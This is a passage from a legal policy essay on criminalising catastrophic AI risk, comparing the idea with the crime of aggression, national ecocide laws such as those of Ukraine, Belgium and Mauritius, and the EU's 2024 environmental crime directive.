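Governments would also raise the development objection against an AI crime. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a resolution, drafted by China, that urged countries to help developing states build their AI capacity. Governments that want AI to improve their hospitals, schools and public services would be suspicious of a criminal law that seemed to reserve the most capable models for the countries that already had them. Some states had the same suspicion of the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It promised that states that gave up nuclear weapons would have access to peaceful nuclear technology, but India has never joined and calls the treaty discriminatory.

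The argument that latecomers deserve looser rules is weaker for AI than for climate change. Rich countries have used up much of the carbon that the world can safely emit, so poorer countries can reasonably claim a larger share of what is left. A model that can help somebody make a biological weapon is as dangerous in Nairobi as in California, so no country can claim a fair share of that risk. Poorer countries have a stronger claim to AI's benefits than to looser rules, and an AI crime would be easier to defend if its supporters also offered access to safe models and the computing power to run them. The definition should also depend on how dangerous a model is when a developer releases it. A fixed limit on computing power might still apply to a developer who released the same model in ten years' time, even if other people's defences had made it harmless by then.

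The sovereignty objection to an AI crime would rest on national security rather than on permanent sovereignty over natural resources. The resource principle has little to do with software, and an AI catastrophe would be much more likely than a poisoned lake to harm other countries. National security concerns make governments more secretive and probably more stubborn. A state that regards its leading AI company as a military asset won't welcome foreign prosecutors asking for the company's test results.

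Selective prosecution would also take a different form with AI. The people who control the most capable models are rich and well connected, so Hamilton's cocoa farmers have no obvious counterpart among them. But if the court could prosecute only developers in member states, such as France, Japan and Kenya, its first defendant might be the head of a small company that had copied, less carefully, what leading American and Chinese companies had already done.

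This would strengthen the charge that the leading companies want strict rules to keep others out. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research group Google Brain, said in 2023 that some large technology companies were stoking fear of human extinction to avoid competing with open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. His accusation was about regulation. Licensing and compulsory audits cost money, and a large company can afford them more easily than a small one.

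Unlike licensing, a crime modelled on ecocide would not require newcomers to get permission before starting work, so it would burden them less in that respect. Its knowledge requirement would even favour them, because a large company that tests its models thoroughly will know about their dangers, while a small one that tests nothing can plead ignorance. This would discourage testing, but it also counts against the objection that the crime would protect incumbents.

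The "unlawful" and "wanton" parts of the definition could still favour established companies. If national law required licences that only a few companies could afford, a newcomer's lack of a licence might count as the "unlawful" element of an international crime. Under the "wanton" part, a company with a billion users could argue that its next model would help cure diseases and raise incomes worldwide. A newcomer taking the same risk could claim only far smaller benefits, and might be convicted where the larger company was acquitted.

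## What does the crime of aggression show about adding a new international crime?

Aggression is the only one of the ICC's four crimes that the court could not try when it opened. States took twenty years after adopting the Rome Statute to give the court that power, even though the Statute already listed the crime and judges had convicted people of it in the 1940s. Ecocide has neither advantage, so its supporters are asking states to make a larger change.

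### From Nuremberg to July 2018

The Allies tried leading Nazis at Nuremberg under an August 1945 charter that let the judges try "crimes against peace", which meant planning, preparing, starting or waging a war of aggression, or joining a common plan to do so. The tribunal convicted twelve of the twenty-two officials accused of these crimes (Nerlich, 2017, *The Crime of Aggression and Modes of Liability*). After the trials at Nuremberg and Tokyo, about seventy years passed before another international court could try anyone for aggression.

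The delegates who wrote the Rome Statute in 1998 wanted to include aggression but could not agree on a definition or on when the court could act, so they listed the crime and left both questions for later. A special working group discussed them from 2003 to 2009, and a review conference in Kampala, Uganda, adopted a text by consensus in June 2010.

Even after states adopted the Kampala text, the court could not prosecute the crime of aggression. The text required thirty ratifications, a further year's wait, and another decision by the member states after 1 January 2017. The member states made that decision in the early hours of 15 December 2017, after ten days of negotiation, according to the Coalition for the International Criminal Court's *Historic activation of the Crime of Aggression*.

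| Stage | Date | Years since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Nuremberg Charter | August 1945 | |
| Rome Statute lists aggression without defining it | July 1998 | 53 |
| Special working group begins | 2003 | 5 |
| Kampala conference adopts a definition | June 2010 | 7 |
| Member states vote to activate the crime | December 2017 | 7½ |
| The court's power takes effect | July 2018 | ½ |

States argued longest about whom the court could try. The wording of the crime does not explain most of the delay, since the list of acts in the definition dates from a 1974 UN General Assembly resolution and Germany proposed the core of the leadership clause in 1997.

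### What Article 8 *bis* covers

Article 8 *bis* defines an act of aggression as one state's use of armed force against another state's sovereignty, territory or independence, or in any other way inconsistent with the UN Charter. It then lists examples:

- invading, occupying or annexing another state's territory;
- bombarding it;
- blockading its ports or coasts;
- attacking its armed forces;
- keeping troops there in breach of the terms on which it admitted them;
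- letting a third state use one's own territory to launch an attack;
- sending armed bands or mercenaries to do something equally grave.

An act on the list is a crime only if its "character, gravity and scale" make it a manifest violation of the UN Charter. If a border patrol strays into the next country and exchanges fire with that country's soldiers, it has attacked another state's forces, but hardly anyone would call that a manifest violation. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine is a manifest violation (Trahan 2025, *Crime of Aggression Negotiations Blocked by France, the United Kingdom, and Canada*).

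Killean suggests defining ecocide by combining examples with a general test, which is similar to how the crime of aggression is defined. But the Kampala negotiators could copy a list that governments had accepted 36 years earlier, and Robinson's search of environmental treaties found nothing comparable for ecocide.

Aggression also differs from ecocide in that the attack has to happen. A president who plans an invasion and then calls it off has not committed the crime. Under the rule adopted at Kampala, the prosecutor does not have to prove that the president considered whether the war was legal, although American judges at Nuremberg had required knowledge of illegality. Vanuatu's draft Elements for ecocide follow the Kampala rule.

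The leadership clause limits the crime to a person "in a position effectively to exercise control over or to direct" a state's political or military action. The Kampala negotiators repeated this limit in Article 25, the Statute's general article on individual responsibility, so it also applies to accomplices. A general who knowingly helps to plan an illegal war is guilty only if he is senior enough to meet the test himself. An arms manufacturer who supplies the tanks is almost certainly not guilty, even if he knew the war was illegal.

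### How the industrialists escaped

After the main Nuremberg trial, American military tribunals there tried lesser defendants, including the directors of the chemical company IG Farben and the arms maker Krupp. *The Nuremberg Military Tribunals and the Origins of International Criminal Law* (Heller, 2011) traces the leadership requirement to these trials.

The occupation law applied in the IG Farben trial covered anyone who had been an accessory to a crime against peace. Read literally, it could apply to a farmer who grew more food for the army, or a housewife who saved fat for making munitions. The judges thought such collective guilt unthinkable and held that only leaders could be guilty of waging aggressive war. In the trial of the German high command, the test was whether the defendant could "shape or influence" state policy.

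Heller argued in *Retreat from Nuremberg* (2007) that the working group's "control or direct" standard is much narrower than the "shape or influence" standard in the Nuremberg judgments, which the group claimed to be following. A major industrialist might well influence a government's decision to go to war but would rarely control it. Heller's summary on Opinio Juris adds that officials of one state who are complicit in another state's aggression would also escape liability.

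He is right about the wording. The Krupp judges expressly refused to rule out convicting industrialists, and the Farben judges included industry among the fields in which a person could be a leader. But judges applying the looser test did not convict any industrialists of this crime either. The Krupp judges dismissed the charge before the defence had presented its case. The Farben judges decided that the directors were followers, although one of them, Georg von Schnitzler, had told prosecutors that the company was "largely responsible for Hitler's foreign policy". The judges attributed his admissions to mental confusion, a decision that Heller finds perverse.

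The Farben directors were also acquitted of aggression because the judges were not satisfied that they knew of Hitler's plans, which a small circle had made in secret. Prosecutors in an ecocide case would also struggle to prove knowledge if executives arranged not to hear bad news. Nuremberg suggests that the choice between "control" and "influence" matters less than whether a prosecutor can prove what people outside the government knew.

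Lawyers still disagree about whether aggression has to be a leadership crime. Lemos (2024), in *Is Aggression a Leadership Crime?*, argues that the main Nuremberg tribunal set no such requirement. It convicted the economics minister Walther Funk even though he was not a leading figure in planning the wars, and it held that Hitler "could not make aggressive war by himself". Just Security's *The Leadership Clause in the Crime of Aggression* replies that in practice a conviction required a senior position, and quotes the American prosecutor Robert Jackson, who said the charter's drafters had only the top leaders in mind.

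In 2016 Ukrainian courts convicted two low-ranking Russians of aggression, which Lemos calls the first successful prosecutions since Nuremberg and Tokyo. In February 2024 Ukraine's Supreme Court held that only people who play a decisive role in the policy or direct the military operations can commit the crime, although the Ukrainian criminal code contains no such limit. Judges may therefore limit a crime to senior people even if its drafters did not.

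### The price of agreement

The ICC can generally act on genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity if the crime took place in a member state or the accused is a citizen of one. Its jurisdiction over aggression is much narrower. The court cannot try aggression committed by a non-member state's citizens or on a non-member state's territory, and member states can opt out by filing a declaration.

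The United States was largely responsible for the special rules, according to Trahan, although it had not joined the court. In 2017 Britain and France led a push for a further limit. In the Assembly of States Parties' *Activation of the jurisdiction of the Court over the crime of aggression* (2017), members agreed that the court would not try aggression by citizens of members that had not ratified the Kampala amendments, or on those members' territory. Trahan and some other lawyers think this limit is invalid. If it is valid, both the attacking state and the victim state must have ratified the amendments.

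None of these limits applies if the UN Security Council refers a case, but any of its five permanent members can veto a referral. The Council has never referred a case of aggression to the court.

The world's roughly 195 states form about 38,000 possible pairs of attacker and victim. By July 2025, 49 states had ratified the amendments. If the limits require both states in a pair to have ratified, the court could act in about 6% of those pairs, before allowing for opt-outs. Under the rules for the other three crimes, it could act in about 87%.

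The war in Ukraine is among the excluded cases because Russia is not a member of the court, although Ukraine joined and ratified the amendments. The ICC has issued a warrant for Putin over war crimes but cannot charge him with starting the war. Ukraine and other European governments have therefore turned to a separate tribunal, set up through the Council of Europe, the continent's main human rights organisation.

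The ICC has never charged anyone with aggression. In July 2025 its members recorded that it had not opened any investigation into the crime in the seven years since it gained jurisdiction over it.

### The review of July 2025

The Kampala conference had promised to review the rules seven years after they took effect. In April 2025 Costa Rica, Germany, Sierra Leone, Slovenia and Vanuatu formally proposed aligning them with the rules for the other crimes. Under their proposal, the court could act if either the attacker's state or the victim's had accepted the aggression amendments, and members could no longer opt out. If the same 49 states accepted the change, the court could act in about 44% of the possible pairs of attacking and victim states, instead of 6%.

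A group of 37 states backed the idea, and most states at the special session in New York from 7 to 9 July seem to have supported it. France, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and New Zealand led the opposition. None of the five had ratified the Kampala amendments, so the court could not prosecute their leaders for aggression.

Some delegations said that members needed more time and had not reached consensus, and they raised concerns about the effect on national law. Others doubted that a state should be bound by rules it had never accepted. It was also legally unclear whether the change needed acceptance by seven-eighths of the members or would bind only those that accepted it.

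Trahan thinks the opponents were stalling until time ran out, since they had taken part in six months of preparatory meetings. Bardelle (2025), in *A Historic Chance Missed*, suspects that some feared exposing their own leaders to prosecution. Both writers belong to organisations that campaigned for the change, and motives are hard to prove. But France, Britain and Canada supported a special tribunal to try Russians for aggression while opposing a general rule that might cover themselves, which supports Bardelle's suspicion.

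The five opponents first proposed waiting until two-thirds of the members had ratified the Kampala amendments. Ratifications had averaged a little over three a year since 2010, so the wait would have lasted until about 2036 at that rate. According to the Coalition for the ICC, their final proposal limited the wait to seven years.

Non-party states also objected. China argued that only the Security Council could decide whether a state had committed aggression. The United States, which had sanctioned four ICC judges the month before, threatened further action unless the court dropped its cases against Americans and Israelis.

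Bardelle doubts that the proposal could have won the 84 votes it needed. More than twenty members were absent, so about twenty abstentions or votes against would have defeated it, and many supporters were unwilling to abandon consensus. The Assembly of States Parties' *The review of the amendments on the crime of aggression* (2025) commits members to strengthening the court's power over aggression, but puts off the proposal to a meeting in 2027 and a special session in 2029. Members could not agree that a gap existed, so it records only that "many States Parties take the view" that there is one.

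### What this predicts for ecocide

Ecocide will probably take a long time to become an international crime. If its sponsors' filing in September 2024 is comparable to the listing of aggression in 1998, the same pace would bring the crime into force in 2044. Comparing the filing instead to the end of the special working group's work on aggression in 2009 gives 2033, but this assumes that states will broadly accept the 2021 definition, which they have barely begun to negotiate. However, states introduced the seven-year wait for activation at Kampala. Under the ordinary amendment procedure, ecocide could take effect for the first states a year after they accepted it.

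One precedent cannot support a precise forecast. Aggression was also unusually sensitive, because only people who run governments can be charged with it and because it overlaps with the Security Council's work. Governments may find it easier to accept a crime that mainly exposes company executives to prosecution. But the ecocide definition covers ministers too, and governments often protect companies that employ many voters.

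States are also likely to narrow the definition of a new crime. Between Nuremberg and Kampala, they limited aggression to "manifest" violations of the UN Charter and adopted a stricter leadership test. Ecocide's negotiators might likewise require damage to be not only severe but also widespread and long-term.

Non-party states would very probably ask for an exemption, and they would have a reasonable argument for one. Suppose that Vanuatu accepts the ecocide amendment and France does not. Under the Statute's ordinary rules, the Court could not try a French executive whose company poisoned a river in Vanuatu, because an amendment to the crimes does not apply to citizens of members that have not accepted it. The Court could try an American executive who did the same thing, because this protection does not extend to non-parties. The United States would surely call this unfair. Negotiators could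 fix this by exempting non-parties too, as they did at Kampala, but that would put many of the world's largest polluters outside the Court's jurisdiction. The same exemption in an AI crime would protect most of the people who build frontier models.

Ecocide has no leadership clause. If negotiators copied the one for aggression unchanged, it would exclude many of ecocide's likely defendants, who are private businesspeople. A minister who approved a dangerous mine could be guilty while the executive who ran it could not. Without any such limit, the ordinary rules on accomplices would apply, so a company's employees could be guilty if they knowingly helped, which would again raise the Farben judges' worry about collective guilt.

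The 2021 definition of ecocide limits liability mainly by requiring knowledge. A truck driver at a mine who has never heard of engineers' warnings about a failing dam would not be liable. It is harder to say what should happen to the engineer who wrote the report on the dam and kept working at the mine, or to a director who read it and said nothing.

The American judges at Nuremberg held that an official who learned that a planned war was illegal was guilty if he could have influenced the policy and failed to try. An official who protested internally was not guilty merely because the protest failed, and he had no duty to warn the enemy. If ICC judges applied these rules to ecocide, the engineer would probably be safe from conviction because she had sent a written warning to people who could stop the danger, but the director who stayed silent would not.

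## What have national ecocide laws achieved?

Any country can make ecocide a crime without waiting for the ICC. More than a dozen have done so since 1990, but convictions are so rare that nobody seems to have published a count. Ukraine has used its law the most, mainly against Russian officers since the full-scale invasion of 2022.

The table compares six of these laws.

| Law | Danger or damage | Mental element | Must the act break another law? | Maximum penalty |
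|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam, 1990 | Apparently damage | Not specified | No | Death |
| Russia, 1996 | Either | Intent, including conscious acceptance of the harm | No | 20 years |
| Ukraine, 2001 | Either | The same | No | 15 years |
| France, 2021 | Damage likely to last at least seven years | Intent | Yes | 10 years and €4.5 million, or ten times the gain |
| Belgium, 2024 | Severe, widespread and long-term damage | Deliberate act, knowing that it causes the damage | Yes | 20 years; €1.6 million for companies |
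| Mauritius, 2026 | Danger | Knowledge of a substantial likelihood | Not if the act is wanton | 10 years and a fine with no fixed limit |

### Vietnam and the former Soviet republics

Vietnam was the first country to make ecocide a crime. Its 1990 criminal code treats ecocide as a crime against humanity in peace as well as war, but does not define it.

Nine former Soviet republics followed between 1996 and 2003: Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan, Belarus, Georgia, Ukraine, Moldova and Armenia. Their articles are very similar, probably because most drafters worked from a model code that an association of former Soviet republics issued in 1996. Article 358 of Russia's code covers the mass destruction of plants or animals, the poisoning of air or water, and other actions "capable of causing an ecological catastrophe". The minimum sentence is twelve years. Article 441 of Ukraine's code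 has nearly the same wording and a minimum sentence of eight years.

In both countries, then, a person can commit ecocide without causing a disaster. Armenia's 2003 article was narrower because it covered other actions only if they caused a catastrophe. None of the nine requires the accused to have broken another law.

The Russian and Ukrainian articles are probably the closest national law has come to a general crime of creating catastrophic environmental risk. But both countries' codes require at least *dolus eventualis*, which includes indifference to the harm. A mining executive who foresaw the collapse but wrongly trusted her repair crews to prevent it would be only negligent, and so not guilty of ecocide. An AI executive who trusted her company's safeguards could make the same argument.

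### France and Belgium

In 2019 the French Senate and then the National Assembly each rejected a bill to create a crime of ecocide. One National Assembly bill called for preventing environmental damage instead of repairing it afterwards. A citizens' convention on climate, whose members the government had chosen by lot, then included a crime of ecocide in its 149 proposals. The climate law of August 2021 instead created a lesser offence, a *délit*. Notre Affaire à Tous (2021), a group that campaigns for climate justice through the law, regarded the new law as a missed opportunity.

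The offence, Article L. 231-3 of the Environmental Code, builds on two existing pollution offences. The main one punishes a polluter who deliberately breaks a specific safety rule and so causes serious harm to health, wildlife, air, soil or water that is likely to last at least seven years. It becomes ecocide if the polluter acted intentionally. The text is unclear on whether the polluter must have intended the damage or only the discharge, so a careful prosecutor would try to prove both.

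The seven-year rule is clearer than the 2021 panel's "reasonable period", but it is arbitrary. A spill that left a river without fish for six years would not qualify.

The same law created a separate offence of endangering the environment, which covers people who deliberately break a safety rule and expose nature to an immediate risk of serious and lasting harm. It carries up to three years in prison and a €250,000 fine. Grading the penalties this way seems sensible because it lets prosecutors act before a disaster without accusing the defendant of ecocide.

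Belgium's parliament adopted its ecocide law in February 2024 as Article 94 of a new criminal code. *Le crime d'écocide* (Simons 2024), a presentation by a justice ministry official, gave the starting date as 8 April 2026. The government later postponed it, and the code took effect on 1 September 2026, according to EMN Belgium's *New Criminal Code enters into force in Belgium*. Courts cannot apply the ecocide law to anything done before that date.

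*Ecocide à la Bruxelloise* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) describes how Belgium narrowed its definition of ecocide before adopting it. A member of parliament had proposed the 2021 panel's definition word for word. The government's legal experts required the damage to be severe, widespread and long-term, all at once. The governing coalition then dropped the word "wanton" and required defendants to know that their act causes the damage, not just that there is a real probability of it. According to the article, this knowledge will be nearly impossible to prove.

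That may be slightly too pessimistic. According to Simons, the new code's general definition of intent includes awareness that a consequence could follow in the normal course of events, so a prosecutor could ask judges to read Article 94 in light of that definition. But Article 94's own wording is stricter, and judges would probably follow it. Under that wording, an executive whose engineers estimated a 70% chance that her dam would fail would not know that she was causing damage, and she would have caused none while the dam stood.

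Constitutional limits narrowed the offence further. Belgium's three regions make most environmental law, and the Council of State, which advises on bills, said in June 2023 that the federal parliament could not adopt such a broad crime. The government responded by limiting the offence to acts that either breach federal law or a treaty binding the federal authorities, or take place outside Belgium. Within Belgium, according to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, it therefore applies only to the North Sea and nuclear waste. A company that deliberately poisoned the river Meuse would almost certainly not commit federal ecocide.

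Belgian courts can hear some cases about damage abroad, but only if the country where it occurs also punishes ecocide, according to the government's press service, News.belgium. A Belgian executive could in principle face trial in Brussels for destroying a lagoon in Mauritius, but not for doing the same in a country without an ecocide law. Belgian law therefore gives the least help to the places with the weakest protection.

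The penalties for companies are also weak. Individuals face more than fifteen and up to twenty years in prison, while the law as adopted in 2024 sets the fine for a company at between €1.2 million and €1.6 million. For a mine that expects to earn $500 million, the maximum fine is well under 1% of that amount. The basic fine matters far less than judges' power, noted by Simons, to add a financial penalty based on the profit the offender made or hoped to make.

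Stop Ecocide International expects Belgium's regions to change their own laws too, because they must also comply with the EU's new rules on environmental crime (*Belgium's ecocide law enters into force*, 2026). Until they do, Belgium's severe penalty for ecocide applies to very little of the country's pollution.

### Mauritius, and how many countries to count

Mauritius adopted the newest law in April 2026, as part of a bill against money laundering. The new crime went almost unnoticed in the debate, according to *Ecocide, the first step towards a fully integrated eco-centric legal framework?* (L'Express, 2026). The law took effect on 18 April (Bellouard and Dabee, *Mauritius criminalises Ecocide*, 2026).

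The Parliament of Mauritius (2026) adopted a text that closely follows the panel's definition, so creating a danger of damage is enough for the crime. However, damage counts as widespread only if it affects an entire ecosystem, an entire species or a large number of people. Parliament left out damage that crosses a border, which is understandable because Mauritius is an island.

The fine has no fixed maximum and depends on the gravity of the conduct, the offender's finances and any profit from the offence. Courts can order the offender to restore the environment, bar her from public contracts and withdraw her permits. The state must also recover its clean-up costs from her. These rules should worry a large company much more than Belgium's fine.

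The ship *Wakashio* ran onto a reef off Mauritius in July 2020 and leaked about a thousand tonnes of oil. The captain had sailed close to the shore so that people on board could get a phone signal, and a court sentenced him to twenty months in prison for endangering safe navigation. L'Express gives the disaster as an example of damage that the new crime could cover, but a prosecutor would have to prove that the captain knew severe damage was substantially likely. The prosecutor would probably fail, because the captain probably did not think a disaster was likely.

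Counts of these laws vary. Global Voices reports Stop Ecocide International's figure of twelve countries, while Simons lists fourteen besides Belgium, and adding Belgium and Mauritius to her list makes sixteen. The totals depend partly on whether they include similar offences with other names, such as Uzbekistan's article on serious pollution. Some lists also include Croatia, although Stop Ecocide International's *Croatia moves to introduce ecocide law* (2026) describes only a government plan to add the crime to the criminal code. Global Voices reports that bills are progressing in six more countries, including Brazil, Italy and the Netherlands.

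### Ukraine and the Kakhovka dam

Ukraine's prosecutors have reported investigating 15 suspected cases of ecocide since the invasion. The largest concerns the Kakhovka dam on the Dnipro, which broke on 6 June 2023 while Russian forces controlled it. Its reservoir held about 18 cubic kilometres of water. Pinnock writes in *How war weaponises environmental destruction and the case for legal accountability* that the flood covered farmland, displaced wildlife and polluted the river. Hundreds of thousands of people lost their drinking water supply.

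Prosecutors opened a case the same day, for both ecocide and war crimes. Russia denies destroying the dam and blames Ukraine.

The damage is comparatively easy to prove, because Article 441 does not say how widespread or long-lasting it must be. Under the war crime in the Rome Statute, the defence could argue that the damage was not long-term, since young willows and poplars soon covered much of the empty reservoir bed, but that argument would matter much less in a Ukrainian court.

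The cause is harder to prove. Many engineers think an explosion inside the structure is the most likely cause, but the dam had also suffered earlier damage, and the water had risen unusually high in the weeks before the collapse. If an officer blew up the dam, he plainly intended a disaster. If the Russian managers let the water rise and trusted the dam to hold, their lawyers could argue that they were only negligent.

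Prosecutors could use Article 441 to get around this difficulty. In October 2022 President Zelensky said that Russian troops had mined the dam. If prosecutors could prove it, they could argue that laying the mines was itself an action that might cause an environmental disaster. The crime would then have been complete eight months before the flood, and the court would not need to decide what broke the dam.

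Prosecutors would still have to identify the people responsible. The dam stood in occupied territory, so Ukrainian investigators could not examine it properly or question the people who ran it. The suspects are presumably in Russia, which does not extradite its citizens. Ukraine can try people in their absence, but a conviction would have little practical effect unless those convicted travelled abroad. No court is known to have convicted anyone of ecocide over Kakhovka.

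The ecocide charge may also add little to the sentence. Under Article 438 of Ukraine's code, a war crime that involves intentional killing can carry life imprisonment, compared with at most fifteen years for ecocide. A prosecutor who could prove that an officer blew up the dam knowing that people downstream would drown would have good reason to focus on the war crime. The ecocide charge would mainly recognise the harm to the river and its wildlife.

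Ukrainian prosecutors have also accused Russian officers of ecocide for shelling a nuclear research facility in Kharkiv. The attacks damaged the building but did not cause a radiation leak. This is a purer example of endangerment than Kakhovka, and so closer to a crime of creating catastrophic AI risk, because prosecutors have to show what the shelling could have done.

Ukraine's record since 2022 shows that prosecutors will use an old ecocide law when their government strongly wants them to. The record is much weaker evidence of whether they would use it against a powerful company at home.

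### Why there are so few cases

Verfassungsblog describes the prohibitions in the other post-Soviet codes as largely symbolic and reports a general lack of enforcement. No reliable figures exist for prosecutions or convictions in any of these countries. France has had an ecocide offence since 2021. Prosecutors there have investigated at least one suspected case, over solvent pollution near Lyon, but no conviction is known.

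High thresholds are one cause. A Russian prosecutor has to show mass destruction, poisoning or acts that could cause an "ecological catastrophe", a term the article does not define. Judges will probably hesitate to interpret the term broadly, because a conviction carries at least twelve years in prison.

Prosecutors usually have an easier charge available. In May 2020 more than 20,000 tonnes of diesel leaked from a tank near the Russian city of Norilsk, in one of the worst spills in Arctic history. The tank belonged to a subsidiary of the mining company Nornickel. Investigators accused managers of breaking environmental rules, which did not require them to prove ecocide. A court ordered the subsidiary to pay about 146 billion roubles (roughly $2 billion), more than a thousand times the maximum basic fine under Belgium's ecocide law.

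French prosecutors have a similar choice between charging ecocide and charging an ordinary environmental offence. The law firm Soulier Avocats lists ordinary offences that carry three years in prison and a €150,000 fine, or five years and €300,000. Some involve running a facility without a permit, which a prosecutor can prove from the files. Proving ecocide would take years of expert evidence about intent and the duration of the damage.

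Weak institutions matter too. Weiss and colleagues say that the most common obstacle to trying international crimes in the countries where they occur is political interference or a lack of political will, followed by a lack of skills and resources. They are writing about international crimes generally, but their point probably applies especially to ecocide, because investigating it requires scientists as well as detectives.

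Governments also protect projects they value. In April 2016 a steel plant owned by the Taiwanese group Formosa discharged toxic waste off central Vietnam, killing fish along about 200 kilometres of coast. Vietnam had outlawed ecocide more than 25 years earlier, and the damage was surely serious enough to investigate under that law. Instead, the government accepted $500 million in compensation from the company, and the plant later opened. Courts imprisoned several activists who had protested or reported on the disaster, one for fourteen years. No Formosa executive is known to have faced an ecocide charge.

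### Can a rarely used crime deter anyone?

A lack of cases does not by itself prove that a law has failed, since a law that deterred all ecocide would also produce no cases. But the Formosa and Norilsk disasters both happened in countries with ecocide laws, and the law does not seem to have made managers careful in either case.

Criminologists generally find that the chance of getting caught deters people more than the length of the sentence. Suppose an executive who leaves an unsafe dam unrepaired faces ten years in prison for ecocide, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of conviction. Her expected punishment is less than four days in prison. For an ordinary safety offence with a six-month sentence and a one-in-five chance of conviction, it is about 36 days. People do not calculate this precisely, and a wealthy executive may fear a long sentence out of proportion to her expected punishment.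 Still, the safety offence probably does more to make her repair the dam.

Verfassungsblog suggests that the Belgian law might change corporate behaviour anyway, for the reputational reasons Mackintosh gave about the ICC. Nobody has yet shown this effect, and it would presumably fade if companies saw that prosecutors never brought charges.

A crime of creating catastrophic AI risk could have the same problem. Prosecutors might be able to use it only once in a generation, against a company that the government considers vital. It would work better alongside lesser offences that prosecutors could prove regularly, such as hiding dangerous test results or releasing a model without required safety checks. Those cases would also give investigators the expertise and evidence needed for the more serious charge.

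## How does European law punish damage comparable to ecocide?

The European Union now combines a grave environmental offence with lesser ones that are easier to prove. Its *Directive on the protection of the environment through criminal law* (2024), or Directive (EU) 2024/1203, requires member states to make twenty kinds of illegal conduct criminal, and to punish them more heavily if they cause an environmental disaster. The directive sets minimum requirements for national law, which governments can exceed, and does not itself make anyone criminally liable. It binds 25 of the EU's 27 members, as Ireland and Denmark took no part in it.

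### Twenty offences and a graver form

Each offence requires the conduct to be unlawful, meaning that it breaches EU law that serves the Union's environmental policy, or a national law, regulation or official decision that implements such EU law. Article 3(2) lists the kinds of unlawful conduct that are criminal, including discharging pollutants, mishandling waste, running a dangerous installation and taking too much groundwater. The previous directive, from 2008, had nine offences, according to eucrim's *New EU Rules on Protection of the Environment through Criminal Law*.

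Twelve of the twenty offences apply, at least in part, to conduct that "causes or is likely to cause" serious harm, so they are partly endangerment offences. Several others require neither damage nor danger. For example, illegally producing ozone-depleting gases is an offence, and the prosecutor does not have to prove that the gas caused harm or was likely to.

The directive also makes danger easier to prove. In deciding whether damage was likely, authorities must consider, where relevant, whether the activity was risky and lacked a required permit, how far the operator exceeded a legal limit, and whether the substance was officially classed as hazardous. If a company discharged twenty times the permitted amount of a hazardous substance, those facts would therefore be much of the evidence that damage was likely.

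Under Article 3(3), a listed offence becomes a qualified offence if it destroys a large or environmentally valuable ecosystem, or a habitat that lies in a protected site. Damage short of destruction is enough if it is "widespread and substantial" and nature will recover slowly or never. Air, soil and water are protected against the same kind of damage.

The directive uses the word "ecocide" in Recital 21 but not in its articles. The recital states that the qualified offences "can encompass conduct comparable to 'ecocide'". Recitals are introductory text that helps courts interpret the articles but creates no duties of its own.

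All the qualified offences require intention, but Recital 26 allows a fairly broad reading of that word. Depending on national law, it could cover someone who did not want the damage but accepted that it was likely. A mining executive who read that her dam had a 70% chance of bursting, and kept filling it, might well meet that test. Most of the basic offences also cover serious negligence. An executive who made sure no engineer's report reached her could be convicted of a basic offence, although she would probably not be guilty under the 2021 definition of ecocide.

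### What the Parliament wanted

The European Commission proposed the new directive in December 2021. The European Parliament then pushed for an explicit reference to ecocide. Its draft described the gravest damage as "a crime of particular gravity", and a recital specified that this included ecocide, according to Eco Jurisprudence Monitor. Campaigners' lawyers at Ecocide Law Advisory helped the Parliament by reviewing and editing drafts of the relevant sections, according to Promise Institute Europe's *Environmental Crime Directive*.

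The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, reached a compromise on 16 November 2023. It included the graver offence the Parliament wanted, which member states would have to punish more severely, but the articles did not use the word "ecocide". *A Critical Evaluation of the New EU Environmental Crime Directive 2024/1203* attributes the qualified offences largely to the Parliament's efforts. In February 2024 the Parliament approved the directive with 499 votes in favour (Mondaq (2024)).

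This was a good deal for the Parliament, because a heavier penalty matters more than the name of the offence. But the qualified offences cover only the listed conduct, and Jojo Mehta of Stop Ecocide pointed out that the list omits illegal fishing and carbon market fraud (Truthdig's *The EU Passes Landmark Law Criminalizing Ecocide*). In EEB's *Joint NGO position paper* (2025), environmental groups say they want governments to extend the qualified offence to all "unlawful or wanton" acts that cause severe and either widespread or long-term harm. That would bring national law closer to the 2021 definition, although the offence would still require actual harm.

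### Prison terms and fines

The directive sets minimum levels for maximum penalties. If it specifies eight years, national law must let a judge impose at least eight years for the worst cases, but the judge can still choose a much shorter sentence.

| Offence | Lowest permitted maximum for a person | Lowest permitted maximum fine for a company |
|---|---|---|
| Some listed offences, such as illegal trade in protected species | 3 years | 3% of worldwide turnover or €24 million |
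| Most listed offences | 5 years | 5% of worldwide turnover or €40 million |
| Qualified offences | 8 years | No figure, but penalties must be more severe than for the listed offences |
| Certain listed offences that kill someone | 10 years | As for the listed offence |

Each government chooses whether to base its maximum fines on turnover or on the fixed amounts. The two methods give the same result for a company with a turnover of €800 million. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine for most offences would be €1 billion if based on turnover, but could be as little as €40 million if based on the fixed amounts. Governments that want to protect large companies therefore have a reason to choose the fixed amounts.

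Even the fixed amounts are far above some existing penalties. The €40 million figure is 25 times the maximum company fine in Belgium's 2024 ecocide law.

Companies can be liable even if no senior manager committed the offence, as long as a senior manager's poor supervision made it possible and the company stood to benefit. Courts may be able to order a company to restore the environment, close the site or stop trading. Prosecutors can still charge the people responsible, including board members, so a court in an EU country could punish both an executive and her company, whereas the ICC could try only the executive.

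### When a permit does not help

Under the directive, a permit obtained by fraud, corruption, extortion or coercion does not make conduct lawful. Robinson had suggested a similar rule for ecocide. A permit also gives no protection if it is "in manifest breach of relevant substantive legal requirements". Under recital 10, the breach must be obvious and substantial, so a missing signature or a procedural mistake by the permit office does not count.

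An operator with a valid permit must still comply with the permit's conditions and with other laws. A mining executive whose permit forbids adding waste to an unstable dam could not use the permit as a defence for doing so.

Under the directive, new evidence of harm does not by itself make conduct unlawful if the operator has a valid permit and follows every rule. Some supporters have claimed otherwise. According to Truthdig, Antonius Manders, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, said that a company would have to stop if new information showed that it was causing irreversible damage. That would be true only where another law required the operator to act on the evidence, for example by applying for an updated permit.

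This is the directive's biggest weakness compared with the 2021 definition, under which conduct that breaks no law can still be criminal if it is wanton. The directive does not cover new dangers that EU law has not yet addressed. Recital 23 acknowledges the problem and says lawmakers should amend the directive as new kinds of unlawful conduct enter EU environmental law.

### Which country can prosecute

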